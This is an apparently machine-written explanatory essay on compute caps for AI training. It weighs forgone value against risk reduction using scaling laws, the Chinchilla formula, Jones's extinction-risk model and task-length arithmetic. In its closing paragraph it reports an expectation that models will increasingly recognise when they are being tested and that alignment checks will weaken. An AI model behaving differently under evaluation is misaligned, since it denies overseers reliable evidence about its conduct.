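# Do compute caps that cost little also buy little safety?

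## Compute caps, flat scaling returns and the objection to cheap pauses

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation that a developer may use to train an AI model or carry out AI research. Since 2023, several groups have proposed such caps to slow the development of AI systems that might cause catastrophic harm. A cap deprives people of models they would have found useful. One argument for a cap is that this loss has become small, because the largest training runs now add so little to what models can do that society could go without them. Critics reply that a training run that adds little ability also adds little danger, so forbidding it does not make people much safer.

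### Training compute and diminishing returns

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed corresponds to FLOP per second, the speed of the chips. Engineers write the totals as powers of ten, and a run of 10^27 FLOP takes a thousand times as many operations as a run of 10^24.

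During pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text and code. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes a model as billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which the training procedure repeatedly adjusts to improve a score. That score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. To see whether the model has learned anything general, researchers compute the loss on held-out text, which was not in its training data. Post-training then draws out and shapes what the pretrained model can do. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success.

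Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses whenever it answers or acts. A single answer takes very little compared with a training run, but a popular model's answers can add up to far more than its training did. R&D compute is all the computation developers use for research, including final training runs and the many experiments that never become part of a released model. Final training runs make up about 10 percent of it, according to felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, which proposes capping R&D compute as a whole.

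Diminishing returns are familiar from ordinary learning. Suppose a pupil takes a French dictation of 1,000 words. After 10 hours of practice she makes 80 mistakes, after 100 hours 50, and after 1,000 hours 40. The first 90 hours of further practice removed 30 mistakes, and the next 900 removed 10. She is still improving, but each mistake takes more practice to remove. Whether the last 10 were worth 900 hours depends on which mistakes they were, since a missing accent matters less than a missing "not".

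Language models show a similar pattern. Their loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, but each further improvement takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* distinguishes loss from capability, the ability to complete concrete tasks, which also rises with compute but much less predictably. Here, returns are "flat" when a large increase in training compute improves a stated measure only slightly. A claim of flat returns has to name its measure, because the same increase in compute can barely change loss but greatly improve another measure.

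Talk of flat returns became common in late 2024. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* (2024) collected the evidence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information had reported that Orion, a model OpenAI was developing, improved on its predecessor by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might not beat older models at coding. Neither report settles much, because Sutskever's new company had far less money than its rivals, which gave him an interest in the claim, and the Orion story relied on unnamed employees. Obsolete also pointed out that OpenAI's o1 model had made gains by using more inference compute on hard questions. Any plateau was therefore limited to pretraining. Researchers still dispute whether returns are flat at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts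 that the economic returns to extra compute may diminish, but counts the fivefold yearly growth in training compute as a driver of recent advances.

### Ceilings and reporting thresholds

Some of the best-known compute rules set thresholds that trigger duties instead of capping compute. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, developers may exceed 10^25 FLOP, but doing so brings duties such as reporting the model to regulators, evaluating it and tracking serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, also used a threshold to trigger duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using such a threshold as a filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

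A compute cap prohibits any training above a set amount of compute. Under the regime that *The Closing Window* (2026) describes, states adopt such a cap, restrict research that would weaken it, and verify that other states comply. Aguirre's plan combines a cap with a reporting requirement. Developers would have to report their compute from 10^25 FLOP upwards and stop training at 10^27 FLOP.

Four texts illustrate the range. The earliest, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), appeared a few days after GPT-4. Aguirre's essay came two years later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers regard superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *Toward a Global Regime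 for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and on access to them.

| Proposal | Ceiling | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | No FLOP figure: at least six months without training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Laboratories are racing to build systems they cannot understand or control, and need time to agree on safety protocols |
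| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP in total, and 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability and risk, but inspectors can measure and verify it |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP, with approval and monitoring from 10^22 | Nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and a ceiling set too high could do enormous damage |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | No firm figure of their own; they mention 10^25 FLOP as an "initial ceiling" in regulatory proposals | Compute is objective and allows early action, while tests for dangerous abilities miss unknown failure modes |

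The vocabulary in this literature is loose. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention an "initial ceiling" of 10^25 FLOP, but in that passage crossing it brings closer scrutiny, so the figure is a threshold. They nevertheless designed their scheme to halt runs altogether.

The two firm FLOP figures differ by a factor of a thousand, so the caps would also differ in cost. A cap affects training only if it is lower than the compute developers would otherwise use. When Aguirre proposed 10^27 FLOP in March 2025, no developer had yet trained a system that large, so his cap would at first have prevented nothing. The MIRI cap would have restricted training immediately. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so their cap would have ruled out both models, though neither was the largest of its day.

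None of the four proposals assumes that returns to scaling are flat. The signatories of the 2023 letter feared "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", and Al Ramiah and colleagues call total compute a key determinant of what a model can do. Both groups want a cap because they think more compute still makes models much more capable.

### Two arguments for a cheap pause

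Judging a cap requires weighing its forgone value against its risk reduction. Forgone value is the benefit that would have come from the capability the cap prevents or delays. Risk reduction is how much lower expected harm is with the cap than without it. Calling a pause cheap means that its forgone value is small, and there are two quite different grounds for that claim.

The flat-returns argument is a reconstruction from claims that different people have made separately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a frontier training run already costs about $500 million in computation alone, and projections for the next generation run from $1 billion to $10 billion. If a run at that price produces a model only slightly better than the last, a cap deprives the public of a slight improvement and saves the developer a great deal of money. Nobody can state with confidence the size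 of the danger that the cap guards against. Scher and colleagues stress that the scale at which training produces dangerous abilities is unknown, and capabilities have sometimes jumped in ways that the smooth loss curve did not predict. A government that accepts the cap gives up something small and fairly certain for protection against something large and poorly understood, much as a household does when it buys fire insurance. To accept that trade, ministers need only believe that the next model might be dangerous and that they would hardly miss it.

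The argument from unused value is that existing models could still bring large benefits if development paused. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, observes that companies could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and everyone could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Businesses would go on finding new applications and scientists would go on studying the models, which in her view could transform medicine and the economy without getting any stronger. The 2023 letter expressed an early version of this idea in its hope for a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it had and adapt to them. Some recent plans include measures based on the idea. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause during which companies could have to devote all their compute to inference. The Institute for Progress,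 a US think tank, would encourage companies to move compute and staff towards spreading existing capabilities if automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk.

This second argument does not need flat returns. Even if the next model were far more capable than the present one, people might lose little from a pause for some years, provided that hospitals, firms and laboratories are slow to take up what they already have. The *International AI Safety Report* gives some support for that condition, noting that many enterprises are struggling to adopt AI successfully. The argument depends on this condition, which is easy to overlook. Unused value in today's models shows that people would keep gaining during a pause, but not that they would lose little by it, because the loss is whatever a stronger model would have added. If a stronger model would have found a cure that existing models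 cannot find, the patients who need that cure go without it because of the pause, however many office tasks today's chatbots could still take over. The Institute for Progress lists novel cures among the possible benefits of more advanced AI for this reason, and says that nobody should decide lightly to slow down.

Limiting what a pause sacrifices matters most to people who are unsure about the danger. Scher and colleagues do not rely on the sacrifice being small. They concede that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", gives up the American lead and imposes costs on industry and financial markets, but they would accept all this because they regard even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as intolerable. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at a small fraction of that will want to give up much less. The flat-returns argument suits such a person, as well as advocates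 who hope to bring sceptics of AI progress into a coalition for caution. The unused-value argument has a wider audience. Rodriguez uses it to address people who imagine that slowing AI down means switching ChatGPT off, and it answers that worry effectively.

### The symmetry objection

The symmetry objection to the flat-returns argument is that confidence in a plateau, which makes a compute cap seem to sacrifice little, also removes most of the reason for having one. Someone who is more than 90 percent sure that large language models are approaching a plateau should expect the next very large training run to produce a model much like the present one. That model would help cure few additional diseases, give little additional help to someone planning a cyberattack, and be barely harder to control than its predecessor.

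An advocate of the cap can reply that the plateau is uncertain, and that the insurance argument never required it to be certain. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the larger run brings a real leap in ability. The cap then protects against whatever harm the leap would have made possible, which may be great. But there is the same chance that the cap prevents the leap's benefits, so uncertainty raises both the expected harm avoided and the expected benefit given up. To show that the cap provides much safety while giving up little, the advocate must also explain why a leap would affect harm and benefit differently.

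The cost of enforcing a cap strengthens the objection. Flat returns reduce the value forgone under a cap, but not the cost of inspection. The MIRI draft bars anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors would have to monitor far more than the few companies at the frontier. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that enforcement becomes more expensive as the threshold falls, because more actors can then breach the agreement. If the forbidden runs were nearly harmless, all this enforcement would prevent very little harm.

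The objection appeals to people who expect the danger to come from something other than larger versions of present models, such as a new architecture that learns from far less data, or much better hardware. They think a cap on large runs targets the wrong risk and may give the public a false sense of security. The objection also appeals to people who want society to adopt current models quickly and use them as a defence against more dangerous successors. Some people who worry about AI risk share the objection because they fear losing credibility. If they help stop a training run that turns out to have been harmless, politicians may not listen the next time.

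Critics of caps sometimes add that a pause would keep researchers from learning about safety from larger models. That claim is hard to reconcile with a belief in flat returns, which constrains critics' arguments as well as advocates'. If the larger model would differ only slightly from those already in use, researchers can learn from existing models nearly everything they would learn from the larger one.

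The objection has much less force against the argument from unused value. Rodriguez does not claim that the next model would be only slightly better, and she expects AI progress to speed up. If she is right about that, a cap could remove a large risk, and the value forgone would depend on how quickly people could have put the stronger model to good use. Slow adoption might hold back the benefits more than the harms, since a dangerous system can do damage from inside the laboratory that built it, before any hospital has bought a licence. That would be one way for a pause to forgo little value and still reduce risk considerably, even if returns to scaling are not flat. The question for anyone weighing a cap is therefore when the reduction in risk would be large relative to the value forgone.

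## Why cost and risk reduction shrink together in the simplest model

In the simplest model, training compute C determines an AI system's capability K, and K determines both the value V people get from the system and the expected harm H it does. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all possible harms. V and H are both in dollars, so one can be subtracted from the other.

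### How flatness cancels

Suppose developers would use C1 FLOP if nobody stopped them, and a cap holds them to a smaller amount, C0. The resulting capabilities are K1 and K0. Then:

forgone value = V(K1) − V(K0)

risk reduction = H(K1) − H(K0)

Compute affects both lines only through capability. If the extra compute adds no capability, K1 equals K0 and both lines equal zero.

When the extra compute adds a little capability, the slopes of the curves show what happens. K'(C) is the amount of capability that one more unit of compute adds, and flat returns mean that K'(C) is small. V'(K) is the value that one more unit of capability adds, and H'(K) is the expected harm it adds. If ΔC is the compute that the cap forbids, then for small changes:

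forgone value ≈ V'(K) × K'(C) × ΔC

risk reduction ≈ H'(K) × K'(C) × ΔC

Dividing the second line by the first removes everything they have in common:

risk reduction ÷ forgone value ≈ H'(K) ÷ V'(K)

K'(C) cancels out, so flat returns make both amounts small without affecting which is larger. Whether someone should favour or oppose the cap depends on whether they think the next bit of capability will do more harm than good, however steep or flat the curve is. A flatter curve only makes it matter less who is right. In the fire-insurance comparison, flat returns lower the premium and the sum insured in the same proportion.

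The same holds when K'(C) is uncertain. Both lines then contain its average, which cancels as long as the other two slopes stay the same.

The approximation is less accurate for large changes. But if the curves are smooth and V keeps rising, Cauchy's mean value theorem guarantees that the exact ratio equals H'(K) ÷ V'(K) at some capability K between K0 and K1. When returns are flat, K0 and K1 are close together, so the ratio can't differ much from its value at the capability people already know.

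### An example from the scaling of language models

The best-known measurements of how compute affects language models come from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can foresee every word a writer will choose. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate E at 1.69. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which falls as the model gets bigger or trains on more text.

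Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed budget a bigger model must be trained on less text. L is lowest for a given C when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the formula shows that both reducible terms shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the fitted values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is about −0.15, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent.

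With the fitted constants, the reducible loss is roughly 0.30 for a training run of 10^23 FLOP, 0.21 at 10^24, 0.15 at 10^25 and 0.10 at 10^26. Adding the irreducible part gives total losses of 1.99, 1.90, 1.84 and 1.79. The last tenfold increase in compute lowers total loss by less than 3 percent, which is the sort of figure people have in mind when they call returns flat.

To apply this to caps, suppose capability is the fall in loss, and each fall of 0.001 is worth $1 billion a year to the public. Two ministers disagree about the danger. Anna thinks each fall of 0.001 adds $0.4 billion a year in expected harm, and Boris thinks it adds $2.5 billion. These dollar figures are invented.

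| Cap, and compute without it (FLOP) | Fall in loss prevented | Forgone value | Harm avoided (Anna) | Harm avoided (Boris) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23, instead of 10^24 | 0.090 | $90 billion | $36 billion | $225 billion |
| 10^24, instead of 10^25 | 0.063 | $63 billion | $25 billion | $158 billion |
| 10^25, instead of 10^26 | 0.044 | $44 billion | $18 billion | $110 billion |

Anna's ratio of harm avoided to value forgone is 0.4 in every row, and Boris's is 2.5. She estimates that the first cap loses the public $54 billion a year and the third loses $26 billion. He estimates that the first gains $135 billion and the third gains $66 billion. Both amounts fall by about half, but neither minister has a reason to change position. The decline per FLOP is far steeper. The third step takes a hundred times as much additional compute as the first for about half the improvement, so each extra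 operation adds roughly one two-hundredth as much value and harm.

The numbers behind the curve are less certain than they look in the formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points, which they recovered from the colours of a published chart. They found that the DeepMind team's fitting procedure had stopped too early, which a lead author of the original paper confirmed. Their corrected exponents imply a fall of 34 percent per tenfold increase in compute, instead of 30 percent. Extrapolation is a bigger worry, because the last two rows of the table go far beyond the evidence of Hoffmann and colleagues, who used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train Chinchilla, the model that tested their predictions. They also noticed a slight curvature in the relation between compute and loss, which they left for others to study. *Skaling*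 (2026) tested the formula on newer sets of training runs and found that it still fits closely, although a rival formula usually predicted losses more accurately.

Commercial developers often deliberately depart from the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues' results led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per weight, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained on much more text because it is cheaper to run.

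These corrections don't affect the comparison between Anna and Boris, because they all change how steeply loss falls as compute grows, and that steepness cancels. The comparison does depend on the assumption of a fixed price per 0.001 of loss, which stands in for V'(K) and H'(K) and can't be obtained from a scaling law.

### Costs that remain when returns are flat

Two sums of money do not depend on K'(C). Let F be the cost of enforcing the cap, and let S be the training money that it saves. The cap's overall benefit is then:

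(H'(K) − V'(K)) × K'(C) × ΔC + S − F

As returns flatten, the first part shrinks towards zero, leaving S − F. If the next training run added nothing, the case for a cap would depend only on whether the savings on chips and electricity exceeded the cost of inspectors.

Boris's cap at 10^25 FLOP gains $66 billion a year. If returns were a hundred times flatter, it would gain $0.66 billion. An inspection regime that costs $1 billion a year is a small expense in the first case, but in the second it would turn the cap into a loss unless savings on training made up the difference.

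How serious this is depends on what people would pay for safety. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the sums that Americans accept for bearing small risks of death, which imply that avoiding a 1 percent chance of dying is worth about $100,000 to each person. At that rate, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance is worth $10 a person, or $3.4 billion for a country of 340 million people. Spending $1 billion on enforcement would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by about one in 3.4 million. This calculation leaves out the forgone value, which must also be counted as a cost. Even so, the cost of enforcement is a decisive objection only if the forbidden run was almost harmless, or if inspections impose costs on computing far beyond the inspectors' budget. Jones finds that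 spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he examines, even if future generations count for nothing, but that this depends on how effective the spending is.

The money saved on training can tip the balance in favor of a cap only where a run is worth more to the developer than to society. Companies choose to pay for frontier runs, so they must expect to earn the money back. If a run brought in less than it cost, a sensible developer would cancel it without a cap.

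A training run can be profitable for its developer but bad for society, for two common reasons. Some of the harm falls on outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack, whose losses the developer does not pay for. And some of the developer's gains come at its rivals' expense. Suppose a run costs $5 billion and produces a slightly better system, which adds $4 billion of value, split equally between customers and the developer. The developer also takes $6 billion of business from its competitors, and the expected harm to outsiders is $1 billion. The developer is $3 billion better off, so it goes ahead. The $6 billion is not a gain to society, because the competitors lose what the developer takes. Society gains $4 billion, bears $1 billion of harm and spends $5 billion on the run, so it ends up $2 billion worse off.

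Flat returns need not shrink that $6 billion. If customers all switch to whichever system is slightly ahead, a small improvement can win a large market, and companies may keep paying for ever-bigger runs after the benefit to the public has dwindled. A cap on every developer could then save a lot of money, much as a limit on campaign spending might, even if nobody feared a catastrophe. The gain disappears if enforcement costs more than $2 billion, or if the companies spend the savings competing in ways the cap doesn't limit.

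In the same example, the developer would truthfully report that a cap cost it $3 billion, even though society as a whole would gain. In other cases a developer's losses understate the public's, because its customers would have enjoyed benefits they never paid for. Neither effect changes the ratio in the simple calculation, since V and H already count everyone, but both make a company's willingness to pay for a run poor evidence of V'(K).

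### How much risk a gain can justify

If flatness doesn't settle the question, the decision depends on how people should weigh benefits against dangers. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*) models an extreme version of that tradeoff. Each year that people use AI, it raises consumption by a growth rate g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society can stop using it at any time.

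Jones needs a price for life, and takes one from how much people value small reductions in the risk of death. A year of life in the United States comes out at about $250,000, against average consumption of about $40,000 a year. A year of life is thus worth roughly six years' consumption, a ratio he calls v. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

Population size and society's discount rate multiply both the gains and the losses, so they drop out, just as K'(C) did. Scaling g and δ down by the same factor also leaves the decision unchanged. With v at 6, growth of 10 percent a year is worth a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, since 6 times 1 percent is less than 10 percent. Growth of 1 percent a year is worth a 0.1 percent risk for the same reason. If 10 percent growth carries a 2 percent risk, Jones's rule is to stop at once, and scaling both numbers down doesn't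 change that. He calls these risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how sharply the decision can depend on a quantity that nobody can measure.

How long to continue depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Jones (2025) gave the intuition in a later talk: "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone."

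With 10 percent growth, a 1 percent annual risk of extinction and γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times as high and the accumulated risk is one in three. With the same technology but γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the accumulated risk is 4 percent.

In the second half of the paper, the risk of extinction comes all at once, when society adopts the AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting. Without AI, consumption in the model grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

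| Curvature γ | AI brings 10% growth | The same, and halves the death rate | AI brings infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At higher curvature, even infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than fast growth does. Longer lives justify far more, because the gain, like the risk, is measured in years of life. The loss from a cap therefore depends on the kind of benefit it would delay. In these calculations, the loss is small if the AI would have made rich people richer, but large if it would have cured cancer.

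Curvature also gives critics of caps a small advantage that the straight-line calculation leaves out. With γ at 2, Jones's formula implies that permanently doubling everyone's consumption is worth an extinction risk of 7.7 percent. Flat returns would divide both the gain and the risk by a hundred, leaving a 1 percent rise in consumption for a risk of 0.077 percent. People should accept that readily, since the formula justifies a risk of up to about 0.16 percent for a gain of that size. Flat returns deliver only the first 1 percent of extra consumption, which is worth more to people than later increases. So if harm shrinks in proportion to the gain, the exchange becomes slightly more attractive.

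Jones says that he is not offering an exact answer, and his assumptions bias the result in both directions. He treats a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people would think extinction much worse. He also assumes that a single benevolent planner decides for everyone, so no company can gain at its rivals' expense or leave outsiders to bear the harm. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* keeps this assumption but calls it "a big if".

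The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) measures costs and benefits in years of life and counts only people already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom estimates that they could expect 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent. If it extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, that limit would fall to about 33 percent.

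He also points out that 170,000 people die every day. Multiplying that figure by the length of a pause in days gives the number of lives lost to the pause only if each day of pausing delays the cures by a day. If the forbidden runs would have brought the cures forward by a few minutes, the number lost is the number who die in those few minutes. On the simple model's assumptions, the pause also postpones only a correspondingly small part of the danger.

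### Estimates of what a pause forgoes

There are few estimates of V. On 1 September 2026, Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how much people would lose each year if frontier training stopped or slowed sharply. In his scenario, anyone could still use the best existing models, adjust their weights with perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute each year, improve the software around them and reorganise businesses to use them. He asked for the effects on economic growth and capability growth over one year, five years and longer. Nobody had answered three days later, and nobody appears to have published an estimate for this scenario since.

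*Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a blog post by an investor worried about his portfolio, gives an earlier and rougher estimate. In its scenario, an international agency imposes strict limits for two years from the start of 2028. The investor assumes that spending on training falls by 90 percent and that capabilities advance at a fifth of their former speed. In his central case, revenue in the fast-growing parts of the AI industry is $911 billion in 2028 instead of $1.52 trillion. The shortfall is about $600 billion that year and $1.2 trillion the next. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately drops by 27.8 percent.

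These figures are a poor guide to forgone value. Revenue leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay, and it includes business that companies take from one another. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* also assumes that regulation after the two-year pause will hold progress to half its unrestricted rate, and this assumption causes most of the loss. The gap reaches $175 trillion a year by 2040, more than the whole world economy produces today. One reader objected that the post confuses the stock market with the economy, since investors who sell AI shares buy something else.

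The author's calculation bears on flat returns through what he calls training dependence, the share of AI's near-term value that requires new frontier runs. The stock market falls by 22.2 percent at his low setting of 0.25 and by 31.2 percent at his high setting of 0.8. Someone who fully believed in flat returns would use a setting close to zero, but he reports no result for that. He also doesn't estimate the harm a pause would avoid, so we can't tell from his figures whether a pause is worth its cost.

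### What the cancellation takes for granted

The algebra works only under five assumptions, and each of them is open to challenge.

- There is a single measure of capability, and both value and harm depend on it. If useful ability and dangerous ability respond differently to compute, each has its own slope, and the two slopes no longer cancel. The ratio of risk reduction to forgone value is then H' ÷ V' multiplied by the slope for dangerous ability divided by the slope for useful ability. A curve can be flat for one and steep for the other.
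- The curves are smooth. If harm jumps at some level of capability, a run that barely improves a system could still carry it over that level.
- Developers use the same other inputs with the cap as without it. In practice they might spend more on inference compute, data or better methods, which would reduce both the forgone value and the risk reduction, though not necessarily by the same amount.
- The comparison takes place at one fixed date. Most caps would delay capabilities as well as prevent them, and a delay of several years could matter more for a cure than for a weapon, or the reverse.
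- Nobody learns anything while the cap is in force. Jones himself notes that it may be best to wait if research can lower the risk in the meantime. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's calculation to allow for such pauses. In August 2025 he found an error in his code, and the corrected version recommends a pause of some length for certain values of the inputs.

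## What a flat curve measures: from loss to useful and dangerous ability

Anna and Boris, the two ministers in the worked example, disagree about danger, but both assign a fixed value to every fall of 0.001 in loss. Lower loss matters only because of what it lets a model do. Extra compute lowers the loss, a model with a lower loss completes more tasks, and completed tasks do good or harm. Each step has its own slope, so the curve can be flat at one step and steep at the next. Someone who watches only the loss may conclude that a training run adds little when it adds a great deal.

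### How an average hides the tokens that matter

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Its penalty for each token in the test is −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0 if q is 1, 0.69 if q is 0.5, and 2.3 if q is 0.1. The loss is the average penalty over all the tokens in the test.

In a program 10,000 tokens long, any good model can predict most of the tokens, such as closing brackets and repeated names, but ten tokens might decide whether the program works. One might be a "less than" sign where "less than or equal to" would be wrong. A model that gives each of these ten tokens a 50 percent probability of being right writes a working program about once in a thousand attempts. If a larger training run raises that probability to 99 percent, the program works nine times out of ten. This lowers the average loss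 over the whole program by 0.0007, which is worth $0.7 billion a year at the ministers' prices. An equal fall in loss from slightly better guesses at the wording of programmers' comments would be worth the same but would not fix any programs.

Tests of whole tasks measure something closer to what people want, but their curves can look flat too. An older analysis by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, estimated, for different computing budgets, how often a model writes a program that passes its tests. The middle column below shows these estimates, and the last column shows the chance that ten such programs all work if they fail independently.

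| Computing budget | One program works | Ten programs all work |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | 1% |
| $100 million | 75% | 6% |
| $1 billion | 80% | 11% |
| $1 trillion | 90% | 35% |

The step from $1 billion to $1 trillion adds no more for a single program than the step from $10 million to $100 million, but for a project of ten programs it adds more than all the earlier steps together. Because that step multiplies the budget by a thousand, each dollar still buys less in both columns.

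These figures are out of date. Record pass rates were already above CSET's projections when it published them, because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models. CSET also saw early signs that growth in training compute was slowing, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports fivefold yearly growth.

### Small gains in accuracy and large gains in task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. Suppose a model completes each step of a task with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The model then completes t steps in a row with probability p^t. The length of task that it completes half the time is:

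H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 7 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 |

When mistakes are rare, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of the feasible task. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

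The formula also shows how the progress of one set of models can appear to die away on a chart of accuracy while continuing exponentially on a chart of task length. For H to double repeatedly from one step, accuracy has to rise from 50 percent to 71, then 84, 92, 96 and 98, so each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last.

How much this improves the returns to compute depends on whether the horizontal axis counts tenfold increases or FLOPs. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by about 30 percent. If the error rate per step fell in the same proportion, each tenfold increase would make the feasible task about 40 percent longer, so the gain in length would grow with each one. Returns per FLOP would still shrink, because a thousandfold increase in compute would not quite triple the length of the task. Nobody has shown that error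 rates fall in proportion to reducible loss, so this only illustrates how much the choice of axis matters.

### Where the formula fails

The first assumption, that accuracy stays the same from step to step, failed when Sinha and colleagues tested it. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models got the first sum right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its attempts. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fail that often.

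To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The larger that share, the more mistakes a model made in the hundredth turn. Larger models handled long conversations better, but they too made more mistakes when their earlier answers were wrong. "Thinking" versions of the Qwen3 models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong.

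In a separate test, the models had to add up a long list of numbers in one turn. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula holds here, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Gemini about one in 540. Their accuracies per step were then 99.99 and 99.8 percent, so a test of single steps would have shown almost no difference between them.

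The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that every mistake is fatal. A programmer can run a faulty program, see it fail and fix it. If a model with 99 percent accuracy corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, it does as well as a model with 99.9 percent accuracy that never checks its work.

The formula is too optimistic when some steps are harder than others. All the additions are equally easy, but a research project may depend on a single hard decision, such as which question to study. If the model can't make that decision well, greater accuracy on the other steps helps little. Sinha and colleagues therefore regard success at their task as necessary for long real-world work, but not sufficient.

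### OpenAI's loss figures

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how loss had changed at the frontier. On 22 November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the losses of its pretrained models since GPT-3.5. He calls loss "log-perplexity" and proposes that developers agree on common limits tied partly to it. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

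GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki links losses below 0.8 to "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose only from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent at a loss of 0.76. Over the same range, the models went from chatbots to systems that mathematicians took seriously.

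Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects models to recognise more often when someone is testing them, and current methods of checking their alignment to become less reliable.

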